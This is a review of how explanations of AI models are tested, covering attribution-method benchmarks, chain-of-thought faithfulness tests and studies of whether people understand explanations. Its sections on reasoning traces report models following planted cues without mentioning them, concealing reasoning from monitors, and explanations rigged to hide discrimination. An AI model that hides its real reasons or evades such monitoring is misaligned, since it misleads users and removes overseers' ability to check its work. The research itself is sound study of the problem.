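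For the lender's applicant and the first baseline, an explanation that highlights only income has a comprehensiveness of 80 − 50 = 30. One that highlights both income and savings also gets 30, because removing either already loses the bonus. The two explanations differ in sufficiency, since keeping only income leaves 40 points, a loss of 40, while keeping both leaves 70, a loss of 10.

When a test removes pixels from an image, something has to replace them. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) applied more than 15 attribution methods to over 2,000 photographs and scored them with the deletion test, which replaces pixels from the most to the least important and measures how quickly the output falls. The methods ranked differently depending on whether the replacement was, for instance, black, noise or a local average.

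The problem arises even for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Setting an input to zero removes its weight times its value, so methods that rank inputs by that product do best. Adding random noise to an input changes the output by an amount that depends only on the weight, so methods that rank by weight do best. Someone who wants a particular method to win can therefore choose the replacement that favors it.

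The insertion test instead starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the most important pixels first. Its rankings were much steadier across 11 replacements, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the score came from images very unlike anything the model had been trained on. A change in output may show only that the model behaves erratically on such images. No ordinary replacement both removed the information and kept the image natural.

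The ROAR ("remove and retrain") test deals with unnatural inputs by deleting the highlighted features from all the data and training a new model. If those features mattered, the new model should be much less accurate than one trained after random deletions. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, but it requires a full training run for each measurement. It also measures what a new model can learn from the remaining features, not what the original model relied on.

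*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that, for language models, comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests can unfairly penalise an attribution method because its scores lead the test to remove more or less information. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's scores for 116 internal features of a language model with what happened when researchers strengthened or weakened each feature. The scores correlated only moderately with the size of the effect (0.26 and 0.28 in two set-ups) and showed no reliable correlation with its direction.

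### Comparing with a known answer

Deletion tests have no correct attribution to compare with. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) created one in *XAI-Units* by building small neural networks by hand, so they knew exactly what each network computed. Every method had zero or near-zero error on a network that adds up weighted inputs. The mean squared error was larger on a network in which some inputs cancel others, ranging from 0.055 for a method that samples the orders in which inputs are switched to 0.470 for KernelSHAP. Both methods estimate Shapley values, so much of the gap is presumably estimation error.

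The benchmark also revealed a fault in Captum, a popular software library. One of its methods, DeepLIFT, had an average error of 62.9 on a task where it should have had none. When the researchers applied the method as its inventors had recommended, the error fell to zero. An ordinary user looking at plausible scores would have had little chance of noticing the fault.

Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. An ideal attribution would put all its weight on that word.

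| Method | Share of attribution on the trigger word, reliable version | Share, less reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one word at a time | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Shapley values from sampled orders | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.04 | −0.01 |

The reliable version had further training to make it respond consistently to the trigger. The low shares for the other version could mean that every method failed, or that the model's response depended on more than the trigger word.

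This ambiguity affects any known-answer test on a trained model, because the researchers know what they planted in the data but not what the model learned from it. In a test with pictures of shapes on textured backgrounds, about 95% of the attribution fell on the shape for one type of network and about 70% for another, a vision transformer. Lee and colleagues suspect that the transformer used more of the background. If so, the lower figure reflects a difference between the models rather than an error in the attribution methods. Handmade networks avoid this problem, but good results on them may not carry over to the much larger networks that people use.

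Some benchmarks base the "known answer" on how the data were made rather than on what the model uses. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses images of geometric shapes on noisy backgrounds and counts only the shape's pixels as important. But a good model may also need the background. Suppose one pixel shows the shape plus the lighting and a neighbouring pixel shows only the lighting. The best model subtracts the second from the first. The second pixel, known as a suppressor variable, carries no information about the shape by itself, yet the model depends on it. An attribution that highlights this pixel is faithful to the model but scores lower on the benchmark. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) cites earlier work in which some attribution methods did worse on such images than simple edge detectors that ignore the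 model. That finding is harder to interpret because the scoring can penalize faithful attributions.

### Changing the model

An attribution is supposed to describe the model, so it should change when the model does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test that replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer or all at once, and compares the attribution method's heatmaps before and after. If the heatmaps look alike, the method cannot be showing what the network learned.

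Sarpong and Commey collected the published results for this test. Seven methods passed, two (guided backpropagation and deconvolution) failed, and the Grad-CAM family of heatmaps had mixed results. They list no results for LIME, KernelSHAP or the version of SHAP for decision trees.

Whether a method fails the test can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation now passed, highlighting the relevant object for the trained network but not for the random one. When an image contains a single object, a good map and a meaningless one may both trace its outline, which makes them hard to distinguish with this test.

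In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) varied what the network had learned, a subtler change than scrambling it. They made three training sets from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image, so the watermark was a useful clue. In the second, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, and in the third, none did.

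The networks trained on the first set did use the watermark as a clue. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, they scored 0.92 at telling the animals apart in similar pictures, but only 0.79 when the watermark no longer went with dogs. Networks trained on the second set scored about 0.89 on both kinds of pictures.

The researchers then applied five attribution methods and calculated the ratio of the watermarked area's importance to the average for the picture. The presence of a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the network had learned to use it as a clue explained at most 3%. All five methods highlighted the watermark even for networks that had never seen one in training, and their maps resembled the output of an edge detector.

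A highlighted watermark is therefore very weak evidence that the model relies on it as a shortcut, since the likelihood ratio for that claim is close to 1. Two of the five methods, Integrated Gradients and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, had passed the earlier test with random weights, so passing that test is not enough to make a method's highlights good evidence of a shortcut. However, Clark and colleagues discarded the sign of the scores, so their analysis would not have distinguished a network in which the watermark counted towards "dog" from one in which it counted against it.

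### Small changes to the input

If a slight change to the input leaves the model's behaviour the same, one would expect the explanation to stay the same too. In *Evaluating Explainability*, researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration tested this on synthetic mammograms. They varied the X-ray dose and rotated the images, then turned the heatmaps back for comparison. The accuracy of the model stayed stable, but the heatmaps shifted noticeably. (One of the rotations was 50 degrees, which is hardly slight.)

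Lee and colleagues measured the largest change in attribution scores after a small shift in the input to networks prone to abrupt changes in slope. On trained networks, the average largest change was 1.0 for Shapley values from sampled orders, 17.9 for Integrated Gradients and 96.6 for multiplying each input by its gradient.

Stability is a weak sign of fidelity. A method that coloured the middle of every lesion, regardless of how the model worked, would get a perfect score on a stability test. A faithful explanation also has to change if the model changes abruptly. Even when accuracy is constant, a model may reach the same answers from different pixels.

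Random noise can also make an explanation look stable. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) replaced exact ages with age bands and measured how much the attribution scores changed. LIME's scores varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's between runs. Switching to age bands disturbed LIME's ranking of features less than rerunning LIME on the same case did, which made LIME seem robust, but the noise may have hidden a real effect. The experiment could not separate this from other possible causes.

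Baer and colleagues point out that deletion tests and known-answer tests can give conflicting results for the same explanation, and neither shows whether a more faithful explanation helps people understand the model.

### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attributions at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

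The researchers then compared six methods with one another. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, they took the 11 words that each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words were in the same position on both lists. On photographs, agreement between methods depended on what they scored. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of the picture, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

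Some disagreement is harmless, as when the lender's applicant received two different sets of correct scores because the baselines differed. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that the methods explain the same output, use the same features and baseline, and have drawn enough samples. Only disagreement that remains after these checks is informative about the methods.

Practitioners seem to choose between conflicting explanations less systematically. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and the gradient multiplied by the input in 7.0% of those that involved it. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and 32% were that one explanation matched intuition better. Choosing by intuition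 selects for plausibility, so it will tend to discard an attribution that correctly shows the model doing something strange. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two suggested measuring fidelity.

These groups were small, but a more recent survey gives a similar impression. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Those who used feature attribution named 16 different techniques. Of all respondents, 53% chose their explanation method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29% because rigorous research supported it. Nearly a quarter either assumed faithfulness or did not evaluate it, and 44% said not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem. Even so, three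 quarters found explanations at least moderately helpful.

### Attributions that hide what a model does

Sarpong and Commey also describe earlier work in which researchers deliberately produced misleading attributions. In one demonstration, tiny changes to an image barely changed the prediction but greatly changed the heatmap. In another, a model discriminated against a protected group on realistic data, but its LIME and KernelSHAP explanations looked innocuous. This was possible because both methods rely on the model's outputs for artificial inputs, and a model can behave differently on those than on data about real people.

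Restricting the queries to realistic inputs would close this gap, but that requires another model of what realistic inputs look like, which may also be wrong. Although the demonstrations don't show how often anyone exploits the gap in practice, they mean that an auditor who suspects a company of discrimination cannot clear it based on such an explanation.

An attribution can also make a model look fair when nobody is trying to deceive. If a lending model does not use ethnicity but uses postcodes that closely track it, the version of SHAP that fills in each feature separately gives ethnicity a score of zero. That score accurately reflects which inputs the model uses. The version that accounts for correlations between features would generally give ethnicity a nonzero score. A zero from the first version therefore does not show that the model treats ethnic groups alike.

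### Models that people can read directly

One way to avoid the problem is to use a model that needs no separate explanation, such as a short list of rules or a formula with a few weights. Cynthia Rudin, who co-wrote *Position*, argued for this in 2019. Such a model is its own explanation, so the two cannot differ, and an auditor can check the formula without choosing a baseline.

On tabular data, a simple model may be as accurate as a complex one, or nearly so. Krishna and colleagues trained four kinds of model on two tabular datasets. Logistic regression, which is a weighted sum, and a neural network were each right 84% of the time when predicting whether a criminal defendant had been labelled high-risk. Two complex models based on decision trees did slightly worse. On German credit data, logistic regression was right 74% of the time, compared with 70% for the neural network and 75% for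 the best model.

Moshkovitz and colleagues agree that interpretable models are preferable where feasible, but note that nobody knows how to build many modern systems, including large language models, in this form. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) pursues a partial substitute by training a language model so that tests of its attributions are valid. It defines attribution scores as faithful if they predict the effect of altering the input, within a stated tolerance, and if the model encountered such alterations in training. The second condition addresses the unnatural inputs that undermine deletion tests, but the network's internal workings are still too complex to read.

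A formula is easy to misread even when all of it is visible. In a linear model, a suppressor variable can have a large weight even though it has no association with the outcome. A reader who sees exactly how the model uses the variable may still misunderstand why it is there.

### From the model to the world

If an attribution passes all the relevant tests, they establish that the high income of the lender's applicant contributed 15 points relative to someone with no job, high income or savings. Changing income alone can affect the score differently. This applicant would lose 30 points without the high income, and someone without savings would gain nothing from a high income. The tests also don't establish whether a high income makes people more likely to repay, because that depends on borrowers and not on the lender's model.

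Sarpong and Commey report that published studies still make such leaps, for example by treating the highest-scoring feature as the most important one for the underlying phenomenon. A causal claim like this needs its own assumptions and evidence about how the data came about. Similarly, a heatmap that passes every test can give a dermatologist good reason to believe that the model responded to the irregular streak, but the dermatologist needs laboratory results from moles with such streaks to find out whether they indicate melanoma.

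## Tests of whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

A language model can give its reasons in plain sentences, which seem easier to interpret than heatmaps and scores, but these may not be its real reasons. A doctor might describe a patient to a model, remark that it looks like a blood clot in the lung, and receive a page of reasoning about the symptoms that ends in the same diagnosis. The doctor will probably take this for an independent second opinion. It isn't independent if the model agreed because of the remark, and the written reasoning may not show that it did.

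Many researchers treat a language model's written reasoning, or trace, as showing how the model works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using traces also regarded them as a way to make models interpretable, including 16 of the 42 medical papers. But the model produces a trace word by word, just as it produces the answer, and reading the trace more closely cannot show what it leaves out. Researchers therefore change the question, the trace or the model and see what happens to the answer, or compare the trace with the network's internal activity.

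### The hint test

The most common test plants a reason in the question and checks whether the trace mentions it.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a cue to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the cued answer.
4. Count how many of those traces mention the cue.

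In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions with four options each. With the cue, it keeps its answer on 60 questions, switches to the cued option on 32 and switches to one of the other two options on 8. If the traces for 8 of the 32 questions where it switched to the cued option mention the professor, the model's faithfulness rate is 8/32 = 25%.

Some of these switches may have nothing to do with the cue, because models don't always give the same answer twice. The 8 switches to uncued options suggest about 4 random switches per option, so the cue probably caused only 28 of the 32. If all 8 mentions belong to those 28 cases, the rate is 29%.

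Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they attributed an answer to an authority, or arranged the examples in the prompt so that the right answers followed a positional pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their traces did not mention why. In 2025 Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces before answering. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The traces that left the cue out tended to be longer, so a long trace is not necessarily a complete one. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than models without such training, so older models may do worse still.

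Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions with six kinds of cue. Of 35,856 runs with a cue, 10,276 led to a switch that Young could score. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and averaged 69.7%. The kind of cue mattered more than the number of parameters active in a model, which explained little of the difference.

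| Cue | Switches | Traces that acknowledged the cue |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

(Young left out the sixth cue, which moved the cued answer to the first position, because it adds no text to mention.) Of the cues, the expert's opinion is the most like the doctor's remark about a blood clot, and it was not acknowledged as a reason in nearly half the traces.

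These rates determine how reassuring it is when a trace doesn't mention a cue. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular cue swayed an answer, and assume for simplicity that traces never mention a cue that had no effect. If the trace doesn't mention the cue, the chance falls to 2.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (a likelihood ratio of 0.101), but only to 13% for Seed-1.6-Flash (a ratio of 0.603).

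The calculation works only for influences that someone has thought to test. A model might respond to a patient's postcode or to the order of the symptoms, and a good score on the professor cue is weak evidence about either. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined traces in more natural settings than planted-cue tests and, as Young notes, also found frequent unfaithfulness.

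### Different scores for the same traces

Young reported a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues had reported. Young's cues were more explicit, and the model may have changed between the two studies. Part of the gap may also come from step 4, because a person or program has to judge whether a trace acknowledges the cue.

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces. The first searches for telltale phrases, such as a reference to what the professor suggested. The second runs the same search, then has three language models vote on any trace without a match. The third is Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to decide whether the cue served as a reason for the answer.

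| Model | Phrase search | Phrase search plus vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models for faithfulness under the second classifier and seventh under the third, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. A buyer choosing between these two for the more faithful traces could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same data, depending on the classifier. Comparing rates from different studies is riskier still, because the questions and cues also differ.

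The expert's opinion accounts for about a third of the disagreements between the second and third classifiers, more than any other cue. The second classifier passed 883 of these traces that Claude Sonnet 4 failed, and Claude Sonnet 4 passed only two that the second classifier failed. Nearly all of the 883 mention the expert, but Claude Sonnet 4 judged that they didn't give the opinion as a reason for the answer. The stricter standard seems better for testing whether stated reasons are the real ones, because the model had just switched to the expert's answer and a trace that treats the expert as irrelevant is misleading. The looser standard is still useful, because a mention at least tells the reader that the cue was there. Young did not check any of the classifiers against human labels, so their error rates are unknown.

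### Removing or corrupting the written steps

Another group of tests changes the trace but not the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased them, and then had the model answer. If the answer stays the same after a cut or a mistake, the model apparently didn't depend on the missing or corrupted text, and the trace counts as unfaithful. Paraphrasing tests whether the exact wording encodes hidden information, which a paraphrase would destroy. The researchers found no sign that such information contributed much to the models' accuracy. Answers depended on the trace much more in some tasks than in others, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that the evidence of unfaithfulness was stronger for larger models.

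In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) ran a finer-grained test on 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They deleted one sentence of the written reasoning at a time and counted how often the answer changed, which they call necessity. They also gave the model each sentence alone and counted how often it still reached its original answer, which they call sufficiency. By their standard, faithful reasoning has high necessity and low sufficiency.

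Across 486 medical questions, deleting any single step of Claude Opus's stated reasoning changed its answer less than 2% of the time. In one medical example, a 61-year-old man falls ill two weeks after a heart catheterisation. The model lists the findings, including a raised count of one type of white blood cell, and concludes that cholesterol crystals have blocked small arteries. A doctor would naturally assume that the diagnosis rests partly on the blood count, but the deletion results suggest that it may not.

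Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning decorative, but a step can contribute to an answer even if deleting it changes nothing. If five findings all point to the same diagnosis, four of them may be enough. In a calculation, each line also contains the result of earlier ones, so deleting the first line after the model has written the last removes very little. Kimi-K2.5 got 2% of mathematics problems right without written steps and 96% with them, so the steps clearly mattered as a whole, yet deleting a single step changed its answer only about 1% of the time. In reviews invented for the experiment, deleting a step changed Claude Opus's verdict 3% of the time when a single cue settled the verdict and 35% of the time when the cues conflicted, as with terrible acting in a beautiful story.

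The highest scores may also be unreliable. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 88% on necessity and 1.6% on sufficiency for film reviews that are either positive or negative. Random guessing would recover the original answer half the time, so the sufficiency score suggests that the model often gave no usable answer when it received a single sentence. Missing answers could also have inflated the necessity score. They are less likely to explain low necessity scores, because the model has to give an answer for it to count as unchanged.

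Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure something closer to what a reader assumes, namely that each step rests on the steps that appear to support it. For every step, they identify a set of earlier steps from which it follows. They then estimate how much information the model takes from those steps (D₂) and how much more it takes from the rest of the earlier text (D₁):

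unfaithful share = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

On mathematical and multi-step factual questions, greater unfaithfulness at the answer was associated with greater uncertainty in the model's prediction, but only weakly or inconsistently with correctness. Even a reader who knew that a trace was faithful would therefore have learned little about whether the answer was right.

### Making the model unlearn a step

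Deleting a step such as "cisplatin damages hearing" from a model's reasoning trace doesn't remove that knowledge from the model. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) remove the knowledge itself by briefly retraining the model so that it becomes unlikely to produce the step. They then ask the question again without any trace. If the answer changes, they count the step as faithful.

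*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) gives the quantity that the retraining reduces:

forgetting loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)

Here p_old is the probability the original model assigns to the text of the step, p_new is the probability after retraining, and β is a constant that shapes the penalty. The loss falls as p_new falls. A second term penalises changes to the model's predictions for other reasoning steps, so that the model doesn't forget everything.

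Tutek and colleagues often changed a model's answer by making the model unlearn key steps in its reasoning. However, the steps that mattered did not match well with the ones people found plausible as support for the answer. A doctor reading the reasoning therefore can't count on spotting the step that most affected the answer.

Traces that fail one test can pass another. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran the hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of traces failed. They then ran two other tests on the failures. For one Llama model with the professor cue, replacing the trace with three dots changed the answer in roughly 20 to 40% of cases, so those traces counted as faithful on this test. For the same model, at least half of the failures they could put through the unlearning test passed it. The rates for the other models were often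 lower.

The two additional tests nearly contradict each other. The unlearning test works only when the model gives the same answer with and without its trace, and the three-dots test marks most of those cases as unfaithful. The three-dots test measures whether the model needs the written text, while the unlearning test measures whether the text states something the model relies on anyway. The unlearning test is also lenient, because a whole trace passes if just one step is influential. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the two kinds of faithfulness as related but asymmetric, and warns that training a model to do better on one measure may not improve it on others.

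Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test confuses unfaithful traces with incomplete ones, because a network does a huge number of calculations in parallel and no short text could list every influence. To support this, they sampled many traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the cue. For Google's Gemma model with the professor cue, the chance was close to 90%. They reason that if the traces were truly unfaithful, the chance would not have risen with the number of traces. But a model that mentions the cue in only 10% of its traces would mention it at least once in 16 independent tries 81% of the time, and the user normally sees only one trace.

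Their stronger evidence is that even when a trace didn't mention the cue, part of the cue's influence on the answer passed through the written text. For instance, the doctor's remark could lead the model to write more about the symptoms of a clot, and those sentences could then push it towards that diagnosis. Such a trace contributes to the answer rather than being invented afterwards, and it may help someone predict the model's other answers. But it would still mislead a doctor who wanted an independent opinion, because it doesn't disclose that the remark influenced the answer.

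### Comparing the trace with internal activity

Researchers with access to a network's activations (the numbers it computes while writing) can look for signs of the answer before it appears in the trace. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B using probes, small classifiers that predict the model's final answer from its activations. They call a trace performative if the model has become confident in an answer but keeps writing without revealing it.

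On easy questions that mainly required recall, the probes could predict the model's final answer far earlier than a monitor that saw only the text. Stopping the model once the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On difficult graduate-level science questions the reduction was at most 30%, which suggests that more of the written reasoning contributed to the answer. Passages in which the model backtracked or seemed to have a sudden insight occurred almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large shift, so these passages apparently reflected real changes in the model's reasoning.

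Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, trained a faithfulness detector on how activations change across a network's layers and over a reasoning trace. They tested it on five datasets of traces labelled faithful or unfaithful. With the Qwen3 model, its balanced accuracy averaged 0.749, where guessing would give 0.5. A language model that judged faithfulness from the text averaged about 0.575. The detector still makes many errors, and it requires access to model internals that the makers of closed models don't give their customers.

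### When the task needs the written steps

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR accepts that traces leave things out but disputes that this makes them useless for monitoring. It compares a trace to a scratchpad. A model doesn't need to write about a cue it can use immediately, but if using the cue takes several steps, the model has to work through them somewhere, most obviously in the trace.

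METR tested this on mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely. The researchers then added one of 131 clues to each problem, ranging from a stated answer to a puzzle hidden in an email. A model that now got the problem right had almost certainly used the clue. They also measured whether each model could work out the clue without writing out its reasoning. All three clues they copied from earlier hint tests were trivial by this measure.

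METR used a strict definition of faithfulness, which requires the trace to acknowledge the clue, and a relaxed one, which requires only that the trace show every major step of the reasoning. For example, if the clue is that the answer equals 7 + 8 × 2, a trace that attributes the multiplication to a dream and then adds 7 meets the relaxed definition but not the strict one. The models did not reliably meet the strict definition, even when the clues were complex. Among 21,272 responses to clues that the models couldn't use without a trace, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed definition.

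A separate detector, OpenAI's o3 model, read the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue. It correctly flagged 99.3% of the responses that had used a clue and did not flag 96.2% of those that had not. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 26, and the absence of a flag has a ratio of less than 0.01. The absence of a flag is far better evidence that a response did not use a clue than a trace's failure to mention the hint was in the hint test.

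These figures come from favourable conditions. To get enough data, METR had to use a somewhat unnatural prompt that made the models rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. The problems were also too hard for the models, so a right answer without a valid derivation would stand out. In diagnosis, by contrast, a model can often write a respectable argument for several candidates. Finally, METR's goal was to catch misbehaviour, and a reasoning trace can be good enough for that even if it gives a false account of where the answer came from.

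Later results mostly support METR's distinction. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot and Hao, 2026) repeated an experiment that Emmons and colleagues had run on Google's Gemini models, using 11 models from six families. The simple cues stated a wrong answer. A complex cue might give the answer as (X + D) mod 4, where each letter stands for its position in the alphabet, counting from A = 0. This gives (23 + 3) mod 4 = 2, or C. All 11 models followed simple cues without mentioning them more often than they chose the same option with no cue. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex cues, it was never more than 5 points. The models may have been unable to use the complex cues without mentioning them, or they may simply have ignored them.

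Whether a task needs written steps also depends on the model. Most models in the study had to write out the multiplication of two large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could do it without writing out the steps. As models improve, they will probably be able to do more without writing anything down, which weakens METR's argument for any fixed task. So far, models don't seem to use this ability much to hide their reasoning. In another experiment, with five families of complex cues, no model concealed its use of a cue in more than 30% of cases for any task, even where it could have worked the cue out silently. Dhoot and Hao caution that this openness might disappear if developers trained models against monitors.

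### The trace, the answer and the summary

Most of these tests examine the trace, but many users read only the final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young compared traces with final answers in 10,506 responses where the 12 models he tested gave the wrong answer that a cue suggested. He counted the cue as acknowledged if a word associated with it appeared, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

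| Where the words appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

When the trace contained such words, the answer omitted them 63% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B used the words only in its trace in 19.6% of responses, while Step-3.5-Flash did so in 94.7%. None of the 819 answers from GPT-OSS-120B contained any.

An answer may omit the cue simply because it is short, although the title suggests that models hold something back. Basu and Chakraborty found that GPT-OSS-120B answered 62% of their medical questions with a single letter, without giving any reasons. Young's word lists also include common terms such as "consistent" and "source", which are more likely to appear by chance in a long trace than in a short answer. Still, brevity alone doesn't easily explain the differences between cues. For the expert's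 opinion, 58.8% of responses contained the words in both the trace and the answer, whereas for the answer obtained through unauthorised access, 62.7% contained them only in the trace.

For their newest reasoning models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show users a summary instead of the raw trace. The summary can omit cues that the trace mentions. For example, if a trace acknowledges 90% of influential cues and the summary keeps 60% of those mentions, the user learns of only 54%. Without the raw trace, outsiders can't measure this loss or tell whether a missing cue was absent from the trace or lost in the summary. GPT-5.5's apparent concealment may therefore result partly from its summaries. The high acknowledgment rates that Young found for some open-weight models don't carry over to these commercial products, because he could read the raw traces.

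The doctor who wants an independent opinion can use the first half of the hint test by asking again in a new conversation, without suggesting a diagnosis. If the model repeatedly gives a different answer, the remark about the blood clot probably determined the original one, whatever reasons appear in the trace. If it gives the same answer, its agreement with the doctor no longer depends on the suggestion, although it could still depend on something else in the description.

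## Experiments on whether people understand explanations

Tests of fidelity compare an explanation with the model but don't measure whether people understand it. A doctor may see a perfectly accurate heatmap and still draw the wrong conclusion about what the model responds to. To measure understanding, researchers ask readers to predict the model's outputs, assuming that someone who knows how a model works can predict what it will do.

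### Two prediction tests

In forward simulation, participants typically study some of a model's outputs and then predict its outputs for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with the model's output and predict the output for a changed version of that input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both tests with 32 students. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

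Their forward test had four steps:

1. Participants studied 16 inputs, each with the true answer and the model's output.
2. They predicted the model's output for up to 32 new inputs.
3. They went back to the 16 study examples, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The model was wrong on half the inputs, so participants could not do well by always giving the true answer. The gain between the second and fourth steps measures the effect of the explanations, although a second look at the examples may also have helped.

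Only two of the gains from the five kinds of explanation were clear. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, and a method that showed a typical similar case raised it in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points. The margins of error were around 10 points, so the study could have missed other real effects. The two clear gains are also tentative, because 20 comparisons at the usual threshold for significance produce one false positive on average.

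An explanation can fail in counterfactual simulation because it doesn't cover the changed input. In one example, the model had rated a review as positive, and Anchors gave the single word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for that output. The changed review had "teary" in place of "bittersweet". Because the explanation covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", it didn't help predict that the output would switch to negative.

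### Why the explanation must not give the answer away

A LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees it while predicting that same output can read off the answer. A heatmap could also encode the output, with one pattern for "husky" and another for "wolf", which would let people predict perfectly without learning how the model works. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on different inputs from the ones they explained. Counterfactual simulation has a similar safeguard, because people see an explanation for the original input but predict the output for a changed one.

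Written reasons are harder to handle because they normally reveal the conclusion they support. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that explanations written by people gave away the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. They kept such explanations but calculated the gain in accuracy separately for the two groups:

adjusted gain = ½ × (gain where the explanation alone reveals the output + gain where it does not)

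Suppose 80 of 100 explanations reveal the output, and accuracy on those cases rises from 60% to 95%. On the other 20, it falls from 50% to 45%. The overall gain is 27 points, but the adjusted gain is (35 − 5) / 2 = 15 points, because it gives the two groups equal weight.

### A controlled test of fidelity

Baer and colleagues used forward simulation to test whether people understand an AI better when its explanations are more faithful. They simulated the AI, so they knew its rule exactly. Participants saw a jagged line of 200 points, generated at random, with a peak or a valley added to a stretch of 30 points. The line belonged to class A if the added shape was a peak and class B if it was a valley. The line had many other peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed a heatmap to know where to look. The heatmap marked the location of the added shape but didn't show whether it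 was a peak or a valley, so it could stay on the screen during the test without revealing the class.

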